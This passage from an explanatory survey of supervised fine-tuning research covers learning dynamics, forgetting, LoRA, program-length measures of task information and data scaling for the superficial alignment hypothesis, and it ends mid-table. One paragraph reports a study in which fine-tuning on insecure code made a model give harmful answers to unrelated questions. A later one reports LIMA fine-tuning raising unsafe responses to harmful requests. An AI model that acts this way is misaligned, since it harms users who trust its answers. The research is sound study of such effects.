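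A few gradient steps have this wide effect only on what the examples have in common. Every example pushes the model towards answering, but only a few push it towards the word "mascarpone", so the first steps strengthen answering far more than the use of that word. A new fact needs a change tied to its own topic. This may be one reason why *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024) found that models learn facts steadily but slowly in fine-tuning and need considerable capacity to do so.

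In a real network every layer changes. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the general version for one small step:

$$\Delta\log\pi(x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u)$$

*G* is the gradient derived above, the model's distribution minus the target. *K*, the neural tangent kernel, replaces the dot product of features. It multiplies the gradients of the two prompts' scores with respect to all the weights, so it is large when the same weights strongly affect both sets of scores. *A* converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability.

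Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured this kind of overlap in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The paper studies a side effect of fine-tuning on insecure code, where the model starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf computed the first training step on several kinds of text and compared its direction with the direction that most favours harmful over harmless answers on unrelated prompts. For insecure code, the cosine similarity was 0.0192, which is small but about 6,600 times the value for a random direction.

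Across groups of prompts, the predicted effect of the first step also correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the change Nadaf measured up to 375 steps into training. The prediction mostly reflected how easily each prompt's answers changed, whatever the training text, and harmless chat data overlapped slightly more than insecure code did. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so this is evidence about how training spreads between prompts, not about how a base model learns to answer.

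### Which responses become more likely

To track the spread, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 examples. After every 25 steps, they measured the log-probability of several kinds of response to 500 of the training prompts.

| Response to a training prompt | Change during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The response in the training data | Rises throughout |
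| A paraphrase of it | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The training response to a different prompt | Rises throughout, more slowly |
| The words of the training response in random order | Falls throughout |

Training on a response at first makes its paraphrases more likely too, because they share features with it. As the trained response becomes likely, *G* shrinks, and so does this effect on the paraphrases. Because probabilities must add up to 1, further increases in the trained response's probability then make the paraphrases less likely.

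The third row shows a drawback of sharing. A model that learns to give response B to question B also becomes more likely to give response B to question A, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some of the made-up answers that appear after fine-tuning. However, they measured probabilities, not how often the models produced such answers. They also found that training on one ChatGPT response made other ChatGPT responses more likely, even when their meanings had little in common. A consistent style therefore seems to spread more easily than particular content, which may be part of why LIMA's uniform responses worked so well.

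### The kernel account

If *K* stayed the same throughout training, fine-tuning would be much easier to analyse. The pretrained network would supply a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, and training would only decide how much weight to give each example. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked when this holds. They wanted to know why a model with 100 million weights doesn't simply overfit a few dozen examples. They say that training shows kernel behaviour if it meets two conditions for a model output *f*:

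- **Linearisation:** a step changes the output by about as much as the gradient predicts, so that *f*(θ<sub>t</sub>) − *f*(θ<sub>t−1</sub>) ≈ ∇*f*(θ<sub>t−1</sub>) · (θ<sub>t</sub> − θ<sub>t−1</sub>).
- **Fixed features:** the gradient itself barely changes, so that ∇*f*(θ<sub>t</sub>) ≈ ∇*f*(θ<sub>0</sub>).

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in hidden words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. A classifier that used only the pretrained model's gradients came close to real fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and eight of those consistently met both conditions.

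The wording of the prompt mattered. For classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the prompt made the label a natural next word, such as "great" or "terrible". With 16 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 89.0% and the fixed kernel 88.3%. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was only a colon, and fine-tuning reached 80.3% while the fixed kernel reached 56.0%. Malladi and colleagues' theory predicts such a difference, because a pretrained model that can nearly do the task as phrased needs to change only a little.

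An instruction in a chat template is arguably a well-phrased task in this sense, but the experiments did not include instruction tuning or models that generate text. The test for linearisation was also lenient, since a task passed if the linear approximation recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

Later work on larger models relaxes the second condition. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes when large language models are fine-tuned, but its direction stays very stable, so training mostly amplifies features the model already had. Ren and Sutherland assume only that an example's relative influence on different prompts stays roughly the same.

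### An artificial language with known structure

Unlike these experiments, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates what a model writes from what it still represents internally. It uses an artificial grammar whose hidden structure the researchers knew completely.

Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols at level 4. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols from the level below, further rules replace those, and in the fourth round the level 1 rules produce 16 visible tokens. Each symbol can be replaced by any of *m* pairs, which act as synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so the tokens of a valid sequence determine its whole hidden tree. With *m* = 8, the grammar allows about 840 trillion sequences.

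Luo and colleagues pretrained transformers with 12.6 million weights on this language for 1 million to 10 million steps, depending on *m*. They then deleted half of the rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences from the remaining ones. The loss function and the learning rate stayed the same, and nothing explicitly penalised the deleted rules.

In the sequences the model wrote, its use of deleted rules fell from about half the time to almost never, first at level 1 and last at level 4.

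To test the internal representations, they replaced one of a sequence's hidden rules with a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal states near the end of the two versions. A similarity of 1 means the model treats the synonyms as equivalent. The similarity stayed close to 1 long after the model had stopped writing the deleted rules and fell only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

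The model could also still use deleted rules that appeared in its context, even though it no longer wrote them. When the context contained deleted rules but the correct continuation did not, its predictions stayed close to the best possible until the internal similarity began to fall. Given the first half of a sequence with some deleted rules, it usually wrote a second half that fitted the first and used only the remaining rules.

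### Why behaviour changes faster than pretraining learned it

During pretraining, the model learned the levels one after another, and each took much longer than the one below. During fine-tuning, the time needed to stop using deleted rules grew far more slowly with the level *l*. *m*<sub>keep</sub> is the number of rules left per symbol, and the last column is for *m* = 8 and *m*<sub>keep</sub> = 4.

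| Process | Time grows as | From level 2 to level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rules in pretraining | *m*<sup>*l*+1</sup> | 8³ to 8⁵, or 64-fold |
| Dropping deleted rules in fine-tuning | *m*<sub>keep</sub><sup>*l*/2</sup> | 4¹ to 4², or 4-fold |

The example starts at level 2 because the pretraining formula doesn't apply to level 1, which has no hidden structure below it to work out. The values in the table are growth rates, not step counts, and each formula has its own unknown constant, so the table doesn't show that fine-tuning is 16 times faster.

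Luo and colleagues explain the fine-tuning rate with the fixed-feature calculation above, in which the first step is proportional to the difference between the new and old distributions. To predict a token from a hidden symbol *l* levels up, the model averages over about *m*<sub>keep</sub><sup>*l*</sup> possible chains of rules. The average of *n* roughly independent chains fluctuates by an amount proportional to 1/√*n*, so the signal shrinks as *m*<sub>keep</sub><sup>−*l*/2</sup>. If the time needed is inversely proportional to the signal, that time grows as *m*<sub>keep</sub><sup>*l*/2</sup>.

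They think pretraining scales differently because the model first has to discover the hidden levels, whereas fine-tuning reuses them. That fits the fact that pretraining takes trillions of tokens and fine-tuning takes a few hundred steps. However, they can justify the argument only for level 1. At higher levels the formula matches the measurements, but they can't fully explain why.

### Steady pushes and accumulated noise

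The two kinds of change also depend differently on the learning rate. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly η per step. If the gradient keeps pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps. If the direction is random each time, most of the movement cancels and the distance is only about η√*t*. Moving a weight a distance *d* therefore takes about

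$$t_{\text{steady}}\approx\frac{d}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\approx\left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^2$$

Across three values of the learning rate η, the time for the output to change was proportional to 1/η, and the time for the representations to degrade was proportional to 1/η². At a third of the learning rate, the output would take three times as long to change, and the representations would take nine times as long to degrade. A lower rate therefore allows more change in behaviour before the representations degrade, which may be one benefit of the low learning rates developers use for supervised fine-tuning.

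This suggests the output changes because of a steady push and the representations decay because of noise. Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The representations still decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay without slowing the change in output.

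### From the grammar to English and French

Luo and colleagues repeated the test on natural language. They pretrained a model with 34 million weights on documents whose sentences switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Its French output dropped sharply well before step 100.

A test of the representations compared the model's internal state for real French sentences with its state for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became much more alike only after about step 100, a sign that the model's representation of French was degrading. When bilingual training resumed from step 100, the model recovered its French almost immediately. From step 1,000, recovery took nearly as long as learning French did for a model trained only on English. An English-Turkish pair gave similar results, but in larger models fine-tuned to use one style of code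 formatting, the separation appeared only in some cases.

All of these experiments narrow what a model already does. Instruction tuning partly does this too, by making an answer the usual continuation instead of a rare one, but it can also teach conventions the base model has never seen. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the model adjusted quickly at first and then took much longer to learn the new structure. The step counts in these experiments also don't carry over to large models, where [forgetting] depends on the model, the data and the learning rate.

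### How much changes inside the network?

The grammar experiment's results conflict with the kernel account on whether fixed features are enough. Luo and colleagues trained a linear approximation of their pretrained network on the same restricted data. It dropped the deleted rules as early as the full network did at level 1, but more slowly at higher levels. The full network's features must therefore have adapted in a way that sped up the change. The similarity between synonyms could still remain stable, because it is measured between two inputs at the same point in training, and both representations can shift together.

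*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared released base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. It measured how similar each layer's representations were in the two versions, with a score of 1 meaning they had the same structure. In the largest model, similarity stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. In a separate fine-tuning run on the 13-billion-weight model, the last layer's weights changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

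The layers that changed most were not the best ones to train. With LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, the 7-billion-weight model scored 37.5% on school mathematics problems after training only a middle group of layers, compared with 28% after training all of them. In the smallest model, training only the last fifth of the layers gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Zhao, Gong and colleagues conclude that the middle layers absorb new information while the last ones overwrite old features.

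Their evidence for where instruction following resides is weaker. When they swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned models, scores on MMLU, the set of exam questions, changed by only 0.001 to 0.003. MMLU mostly tests knowledge that both models have, so it is a poor way to find the layers that make a model answer requests. The overwriting they describe also seems to conflict with Luo and colleagues' report that representations stay intact, but comparing two finished models cannot show when a change happened or whether the old information is still usable.

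A high similarity score can hide changes in a model's activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. On one of them, the raw activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of 0.996 at layer 7 and 0.960 at layer 22. The paper then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, and the similarity of those features fell steeply as training went on. Some of the disrupted features were unrelated to the task. Part of the drop may come from the tool, since an autoencoder trained on the original model tends to describe a fine-tuned one less accurately.

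## How much information does fine-tuning have to add?

Comparing a network's layers before and after fine-tuning shows where the network changed, but not how much information the change required. A small shift in each of 65 billion weights might encode thousands of new facts, or only a tendency to answer questions. Researchers test the superficial alignment hypothesis more directly by counting the bits needed to turn a base model into one that performs a task well.

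Zhou and colleagues did not precisely define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" when they proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, so its supporters and critics have partly argued about different claims. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces these concepts with the length of a computer program.

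### Defining the complexity of a task

A task *T* consists of a distribution over inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The task complexity at score *d* is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that reaches that score:

$$C(T_d)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P)\ge d\}$$

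The program must contain everything it uses. One that solves 90% of word problems would presumably be very long, because it has to handle both English and arithmetic. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights θ without counting their length:

$$C(T_d\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{len}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge d\}$$

The difference between the two is the information the model holds about the task:

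$$I(T_d;\theta)=C(T_d)-C(T_d\mid\theta)$$

Suppose the shortest program that reaches 90% accuracy takes 10 billion bits without the model's weights and 10,000 bits with them. The model then supplies all but a millionth of the information the task requires. The information it supplies can't be negative, because a program can ignore the weights. It also can't exceed the length of the compressed weights, apart from a small constant, because a program written without the model could include them.

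In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks, *C*(*T*<sub>d</sub>) is high but *C*(*T*<sub>d</sub> | θ) is low when θ is a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled threshold for "low", so they plot the best score against program length instead. In their version, a good score can require a few thousand bits and an excellent one far more, whereas some critics had taken the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a few examples.

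### Building short programs

No algorithm can compute *C*(*T*<sub>d</sub> | θ) in general. Any working program gives an upper bound, however, since the shortest program cannot be longer than one that already reaches the score. If a 10,000-bit program works, a 500-bit one might too. Vergara-Browne and colleagues searched for short programs using methods that earlier researchers had offered as separate arguments for the hypothesis:

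| Main content of the program | What the program does | Lengths at which it did best |
|---|---|---|
| A compressed prompt with a few examples | Puts the prompt before every question | Shortest |
| Compressed training examples | Fine-tunes the model on them, then answers | Medium |
| An adapter, a small set of trained weights | Adds these to the model, then answers | Longest |

Arithmetic coding uses the model's own predictions to compress the text. A token that the model gives probability *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to store, so the compressed length of a text is the model's total next-token loss on it, measured in bits instead of nats. Text that the base model already expects takes almost no bits, and most of the compressed length comes from the parts it predicts badly.

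Only the finished program counts towards the length. An adapter may have been trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, but the program stores only the resulting weights. Task complexity measures how much information the solution contains, so it can be low even when finding the solution took a lot of training.

### Program lengths for three tasks

The experiments used SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, and the versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. Most experiments started from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before developers added the instruction data used in midtraining. The tasks were GSM8K's school mathematics problems, translation from English to French, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a computer can check, such as writing only in lower case.

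Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model's accuracy to 72.2%. A program of about 1.2 million bits, the size of a typical image file, raised it to 78.4%, and longer programs did not improve it substantially. In translation, 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

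Much of the length of these very short programs is ordinary Python code. The script that loads a prompt and runs the model takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program is of this type, as its length suggests, its compressed prompt takes up only about 650 bits.

Instruction following took more information. All three models reached their best IFEval scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. This may be because IFEval tests exact requirements, which An and colleagues found hard to teach without pairing each response with its instruction.

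Vergara-Browne and colleagues then applied the same methods to networks with random weights. These are the best scores they reached with the 7-billion-weight Olmo model, using programs of any length:

| Task | Random weights | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.1% | 67.6% |
| Instruction following | 26.6% | 68.5% |

Pretraining made the higher scores possible, but reaching them took about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for instruction following. For SmolLM3, the best mathematics score took about 50 billion bits, which is the size of the model at 16 bits per weight, so the best program apparently contained a complete new set of weights. A few kilobytes can recover much of a base model's ability, but not necessarily all of it.

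After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. SmolLM3's best score also rose from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. The 10,000 bits exclude the information added by post-training. Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, and whatever the model learned from them is already in its weights, so the program doesn't have to supply it.

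### An estimate for LIMA

The same reasoning gives a rough upper bound for LIMA, whose dataset has about 750,000 tokens. Assume that the base model's loss on this text averages 2 bits per token, which corresponds to a typical probability of one quarter for the correct token. The compressed dataset then takes

$$750{,}000\times 2=1.5\text{ million bits}$$

or about 190 kilobytes. The model's 65 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take 1.04 trillion bits, nearly 700,000 times as much. The assumed loss matters little to this comparison. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts the usual figure at around 1 bit per token, which would halve the estimate, and a loss of 4 bits would only double it.

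The rest of the training procedure adds little information. The training script takes a few thousand bits, and the 15 passes over the data add almost nothing because the program can loop over the same examples. Zhou and colleagues chose the checkpoint by hand, but this adds only around 7 bits because they had about 150 gradient steps to choose from.

The stored weights take up a trillion bits but may hold far less information. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines found that networks can store about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the 65-billion-weight model could hold 130 billion bits, which is still about 87,000 times the estimate for LIMA.

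The estimate is also an upper bound on what the model had to learn, because 1.5 million bits is enough to reconstruct every word of the dataset. To answer new questions in LIMA's style, the model doesn't need to remember the details of 200 wikiHow articles.

Much less information is enough to produce a weaker assistant. At 2 bits per token, the URIAL prompt would take about 2,000 bits. Hewitt and colleagues' three hand-written rules adjust 15 chosen tokens. Identifying each token in Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 takes 15 bits, for a total of 225 bits. The sizes of the adjustments and the code to apply them would take additional bits.

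### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

Before anyone measured program lengths for this hypothesis, researchers counted how many numbers they had to train. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, wanted to know why a few thousand labelled examples could tune a model with hundreds of millions of weights. They kept the pretrained weights θ<sub>0</sub> fixed and trained only *d* new numbers. A fixed random projection *P* spread these over all *D* weights of the network:

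$$\theta^D=\theta_0^D+P(\theta^d)$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest *d* that reaches 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning. The table gives estimates for models that Google and Facebook released in 2018 and 2019. The tasks are to judge whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing.

| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
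| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

A computer can regenerate the projection from a random seed, so storing the MRPC solution for RoBERTa-Large takes less than a kilobyte. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpreted the intrinsic dimension as the length of the task's description given the pretrained model, much like the conditional complexity above.

They also pretrained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps. The intrinsic dimension fell steadily, although pretraining used none of the tasks' data. Larger models also generally needed fewer trained numbers. But these are classification tasks, and guessing gets at least half the answers right when there are two choices. A model can therefore reach 90% of the full score with much less than 90% of the improvement over guessing.

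Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, built on this result to make fine-tuning cheaper. They proposed that the change to each weight matrix could also be simple, and wrote it as the product of two narrow matrices:

$$W=W_0+BA$$

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is the frozen pretrained matrix, with *d* rows and *k* columns. *B* is *d* by *r* and *A* is *r* by *k*, where the rank *r* is small. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. In GPT-3, a square matrix with 12,288 rows has 151 million weights, while a rank-1 update to it has 24,576. By adapting only some matrices at rank 4, Hu and colleagues cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

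A 35-megabyte adapter file can still hold 280 million bits, about 190 times the estimate for LIMA. An adapter's size limits how much information it can hold but doesn't show how much it does hold.

Thinking Machines tested when that limit begins to matter by training Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. On a general instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset, high-rank LoRA improved at the same rate as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and then fell behind, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

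A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, it could hold 6 million bits, four times the estimate for LIMA, so capacity should not limit fine-tuning on such a small dataset. Even with about the same number of weights, adapters on only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, worked worse than adapters on the other large matrices.

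Thinking Machines accepts that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on large datasets, where training resembles pretraining. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using around 100,000 prompt-response pairs in one setting and 20 billion tokens of ordinary text in another. At 1 bit per token, memorising the larger dataset would take 20 billion bits.

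### Training only thirteen numbers

Reinforcement learning can work with even smaller updates. Thinking Machines points out that a common form of it learns from a single reward at the end of each response, which provides roughly 1 bit if it only marks the answer as right or wrong. In the company's experiment on competition mathematics, rank-1 LoRA matched full fine-tuning. The experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model could learn at most about 320,000 bits from the rewards.

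Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, combines fixed random matrices *P*<sub>i</sub> using a few trained numbers *v*<sub>i</sub>, which many layers can share:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^\top$$

*U*, Σ and *V* come from the pretrained matrix itself and describe its strongest directions. Training therefore adjusts how strongly the network uses patterns it already has. These are the GSM8K results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

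| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained weights. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because it trains the model to reproduce every word of a worked solution, including choices of phrasing that don't affect whether the answer is right. A reward for correct answers contains less information, but nearly all of it is relevant.

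The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show that 13 numbers could turn a base model into an assistant. It also covers only mathematics. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained numbers as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

Some of the improvement may also come from the format of the answers. In a second set of experiments, with different training and testing settings, the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8%. The gain was larger on harder problems, where the average across six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning. One theory from Morris and colleagues is that the model already has the necessary knowledge and only has to change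 its style, for example by writing longer solutions.

*How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) tested TinyLoRA on ten models from four families, including base models. TinyLoRA trains so few numbers that the researchers could replace gradients with a guided search, which tries different values and counts how many problems the model solves. With up to four trained numbers, the search matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning.

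When the models always chose the most probable token, the search overtook reinforcement learning's final accuracy after an average of about 2,000 attempted solutions across the models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning used 101,000 attempts. The comparison favours the search, which optimised accuracy under this same way of choosing tokens, while reinforcement learning had to train on randomly sampled answers. But the search got information about the problems only from right-or-wrong scores, so 2,000 attempts gave it at most 2,000 bits.

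### The same data can cost more on another model

Counting trained numbers overstates the information in an adapter if it would work just as well with coarser values. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, therefore compressed finished LoRA adapters and measured how much of the improvement survived. With *L*<sub>0</sub> for the held-out loss of the original model, *L*<sub>raw</sub> for the loss with the full adapter and *L*<sub>r</sub> for the loss with the compressed one, the share retained is

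$$\text{Retain}(r)=\frac{L_0-L_r}{L_0-L_{\text{raw}}}$$

Their measure, the behavioural rate, is the smallest compressed size that retains 90%. For the same mathematics data, it was 0.41 bits per adapter weight on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics. Their usual adapter has about 40 million weights on these models, so the totals are roughly 17 million and 42 million bits. The ranking of datasets by behavioural rate also differed between models. The amount of information therefore depends on the data and the model together, as the definition of *C*(*T*<sub>d</sub> | θ) implies.

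These totals are larger than the 5 million bits that Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed for the best mathematics score on Olmo 3 7B. The models, compression methods and goals all differ. To reach a low held-out loss, a model must predict the wording of solutions, while a correct GSM8K answer only requires the right final number.

David and colleagues also found that part of a fine-tuning update can be harmful. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with correct final answers but explanations taken from other problems. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. After they compressed the adapter, accuracy rose to 82.9%, above the original model's. Much of the recovery came from compression making the update smaller, and simply scaling the update down had a similar effect. A large update can therefore contain a small useful change along with much that the task doesn't need.

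### Problems with counting bits

The measurements give only one of the two quantities needed to calculate how much information a model holds about a task. The other is the length of the shortest program that does the task without the model, and nobody knows how to find it. The claim that school mathematics is complex without a pretrained model therefore rests mainly on plausibility. The score of 1.1% with random weights is consistent with that claim, but it shows only that these methods fail without pretraining.

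Vergara-Browne and colleagues also don't count Python or any of its libraries towards a program's length, including the code that runs the language model. In theory, changing the programming language changes every task's complexity by at most a fixed constant. That constant could still be larger than 4,358 bits, so the shortest lengths mean little as absolute values. Someone could even hide a complete solution in a library. The researchers say they avoided this, and their most specialised library handles text compression with language models. Comparisons between programs that use the same libraries are more reliable, and a few extra megabytes would hardly affect the contrast with the 24 terabytes of text in Olmo 3's first pretraining stage.

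IFEval, the instruction-following test, checks whether a response obeys rules such as avoiding commas, but not whether it is useful or true. Even the models with random weights reached 26.6%, presumably because meaningless text can also satisfy some of these rules. The training data targeted the same rules. Another Olmo model responded to prompts written for them, and the researchers kept only the responses that passed. The figure of 10 million bits is therefore the amount of information needed to do well on this test, and a general assistant like LIMA could need more or less.

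Post-training for both SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 included training data for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why 10,000 bits were enough for the post-trained models. A post-trained model might need a much longer program for a task its developers had not prepared it for.

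## Where does a small dataset stop being enough?

An instruction dataset can teach a model a way of responding, a skill or a fact. LIMA showed that a thousand examples are enough to teach a way of responding. It is weaker evidence about skills and facts, because its evaluators mostly chose which answer they preferred instead of marking answers right or wrong.

### Style settles early, but skills keep improving

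Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured skills with standard benchmarks. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 billion to 70 billion weights, on one task at a time. The training sets started at 100 examples and grew until the data ran out, which was at 7,500 for school mathematics (GSM8K) and 2,700 for questions that need several linked facts. In each case the score *P* rose roughly as a power of the number of examples *D*:

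$$P=a\,D^{1/b}$$

Multiplying the data by ten therefore multiplies the score by 10<sup>1/*b*</sup>. The fitted values of *b* imply these relative gains from ten times as many examples:

| Task | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Questions needing several facts | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Programming | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Instruction following, trained on detailed requests | 21% | 28% | 26% |
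| Instruction following, trained on simpler requests | 12% | 16% | 17% |

For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics, the curve gives a score of 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500. The curve is based on only a handful of dataset sizes, and it can't hold indefinitely because it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. Within the tested range, though, nothing suggests that fine-tuning stops improving mathematics scores at 1,000 examples.

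Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the wrong answers of Llama 3 models trained on different amounts of data. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the dataset grew. At 100 examples the models had mainly learned how to lay out a solution, so someone who only glanced at their answers might have thought they had learned the task.

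They also trained Llama 3 8B on LIMA and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, given the LIMA paper's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA model's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. Preference judgments evidently can fail to reflect even a threefold difference in accuracy.

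Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their results count against the idea that a few examples bring a model to its best score, but a rising score could reflect a new skill or more reliable use of an old one. Pretraining also strongly affects how much data a task needs. According to their fitted curves, Llama 3 70B reaches 53% on GSM8K with 100 examples, while Llama 3 8B needs about 2,500 to reach the same score.

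### Retraining only the output layer

A more direct way to separate style from skill is to restrict which part of the network can change. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, kept every layer of the base Llama 2 models fixed except the last, which turns the network's final internal state *h* into scores for the next token. They added a trainable matrix Δ*W* to that layer:

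$$z=(W+\Delta W)\,h$$

They trained Δ*W* to minimize the KL divergence between the base model's predictions and those of Llama 2's official chat version. They define whatever this layer can learn as "superficial", because the earlier layers still process the text exactly as before.

| Test | Base | New output layer | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
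| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| Unsafe responses to harmful requests, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe responses to harmful requests, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| True and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new output layer recovered all of the improvement in safety but on average only 58% of the improvement in mathematics. In one example, a customer buys three kinds of pastry. The base model just added the three prices per dozen. With the new layer, it followed a better procedure, beginning "To find the total cost" and working out the cost of each kind correctly, but it then wrongly added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat version gave the right total, $694.

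Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter base model on LIMA raised its mathematics score to only 5.8% and increased its unsafe responses from 66% to 84%. A thousand examples can make a model more willing to answer without teaching it which requests to refuse, and very few of LIMA's examples show a refusal.

However, the output layer is an arbitrary place to draw the line between superficial and deep changes. In the 7-billion-weight model, it has 131 million weights (32,000 rows by 4,096 columns). TinyLoRA improved another model's mathematics by training just 13 numbers, but that change would count as deep under Chen and colleagues' definition because the numbers acted on earlier layers. A change to the output layer can also affect the rest of the computation indirectly. Once it makes the model write "To find", every layer processes those words when predicting the next token. The experiment shows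 which improvements a new output layer can reproduce, but it doesn't measure how simple they are.

### Competition mathematics from a thousand examples

Two experiments from early 2025 seem to contradict the finding that mathematics needs a lot of data. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) selected 817 problems that were hard for existing models from a pool of tens of millions. They gathered solutions from people and from models, including DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. They kept those that explained the difficult steps in detail and included checks of the work.

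Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (*s1*, 2025) chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,029 and used reasoning written by a version of Google's Gemini. They favoured questions that needed long solutions and that two smaller models had answered incorrectly, and they spread the questions over 50 subject areas.

Both groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last row is for a model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output.

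| Experiment | Fine-tuning data | Examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | None | 0 | 16.5% | 79.4% |
| LIMO | NuminaMath sample | 100,000 | 6.5% | 59.2% |
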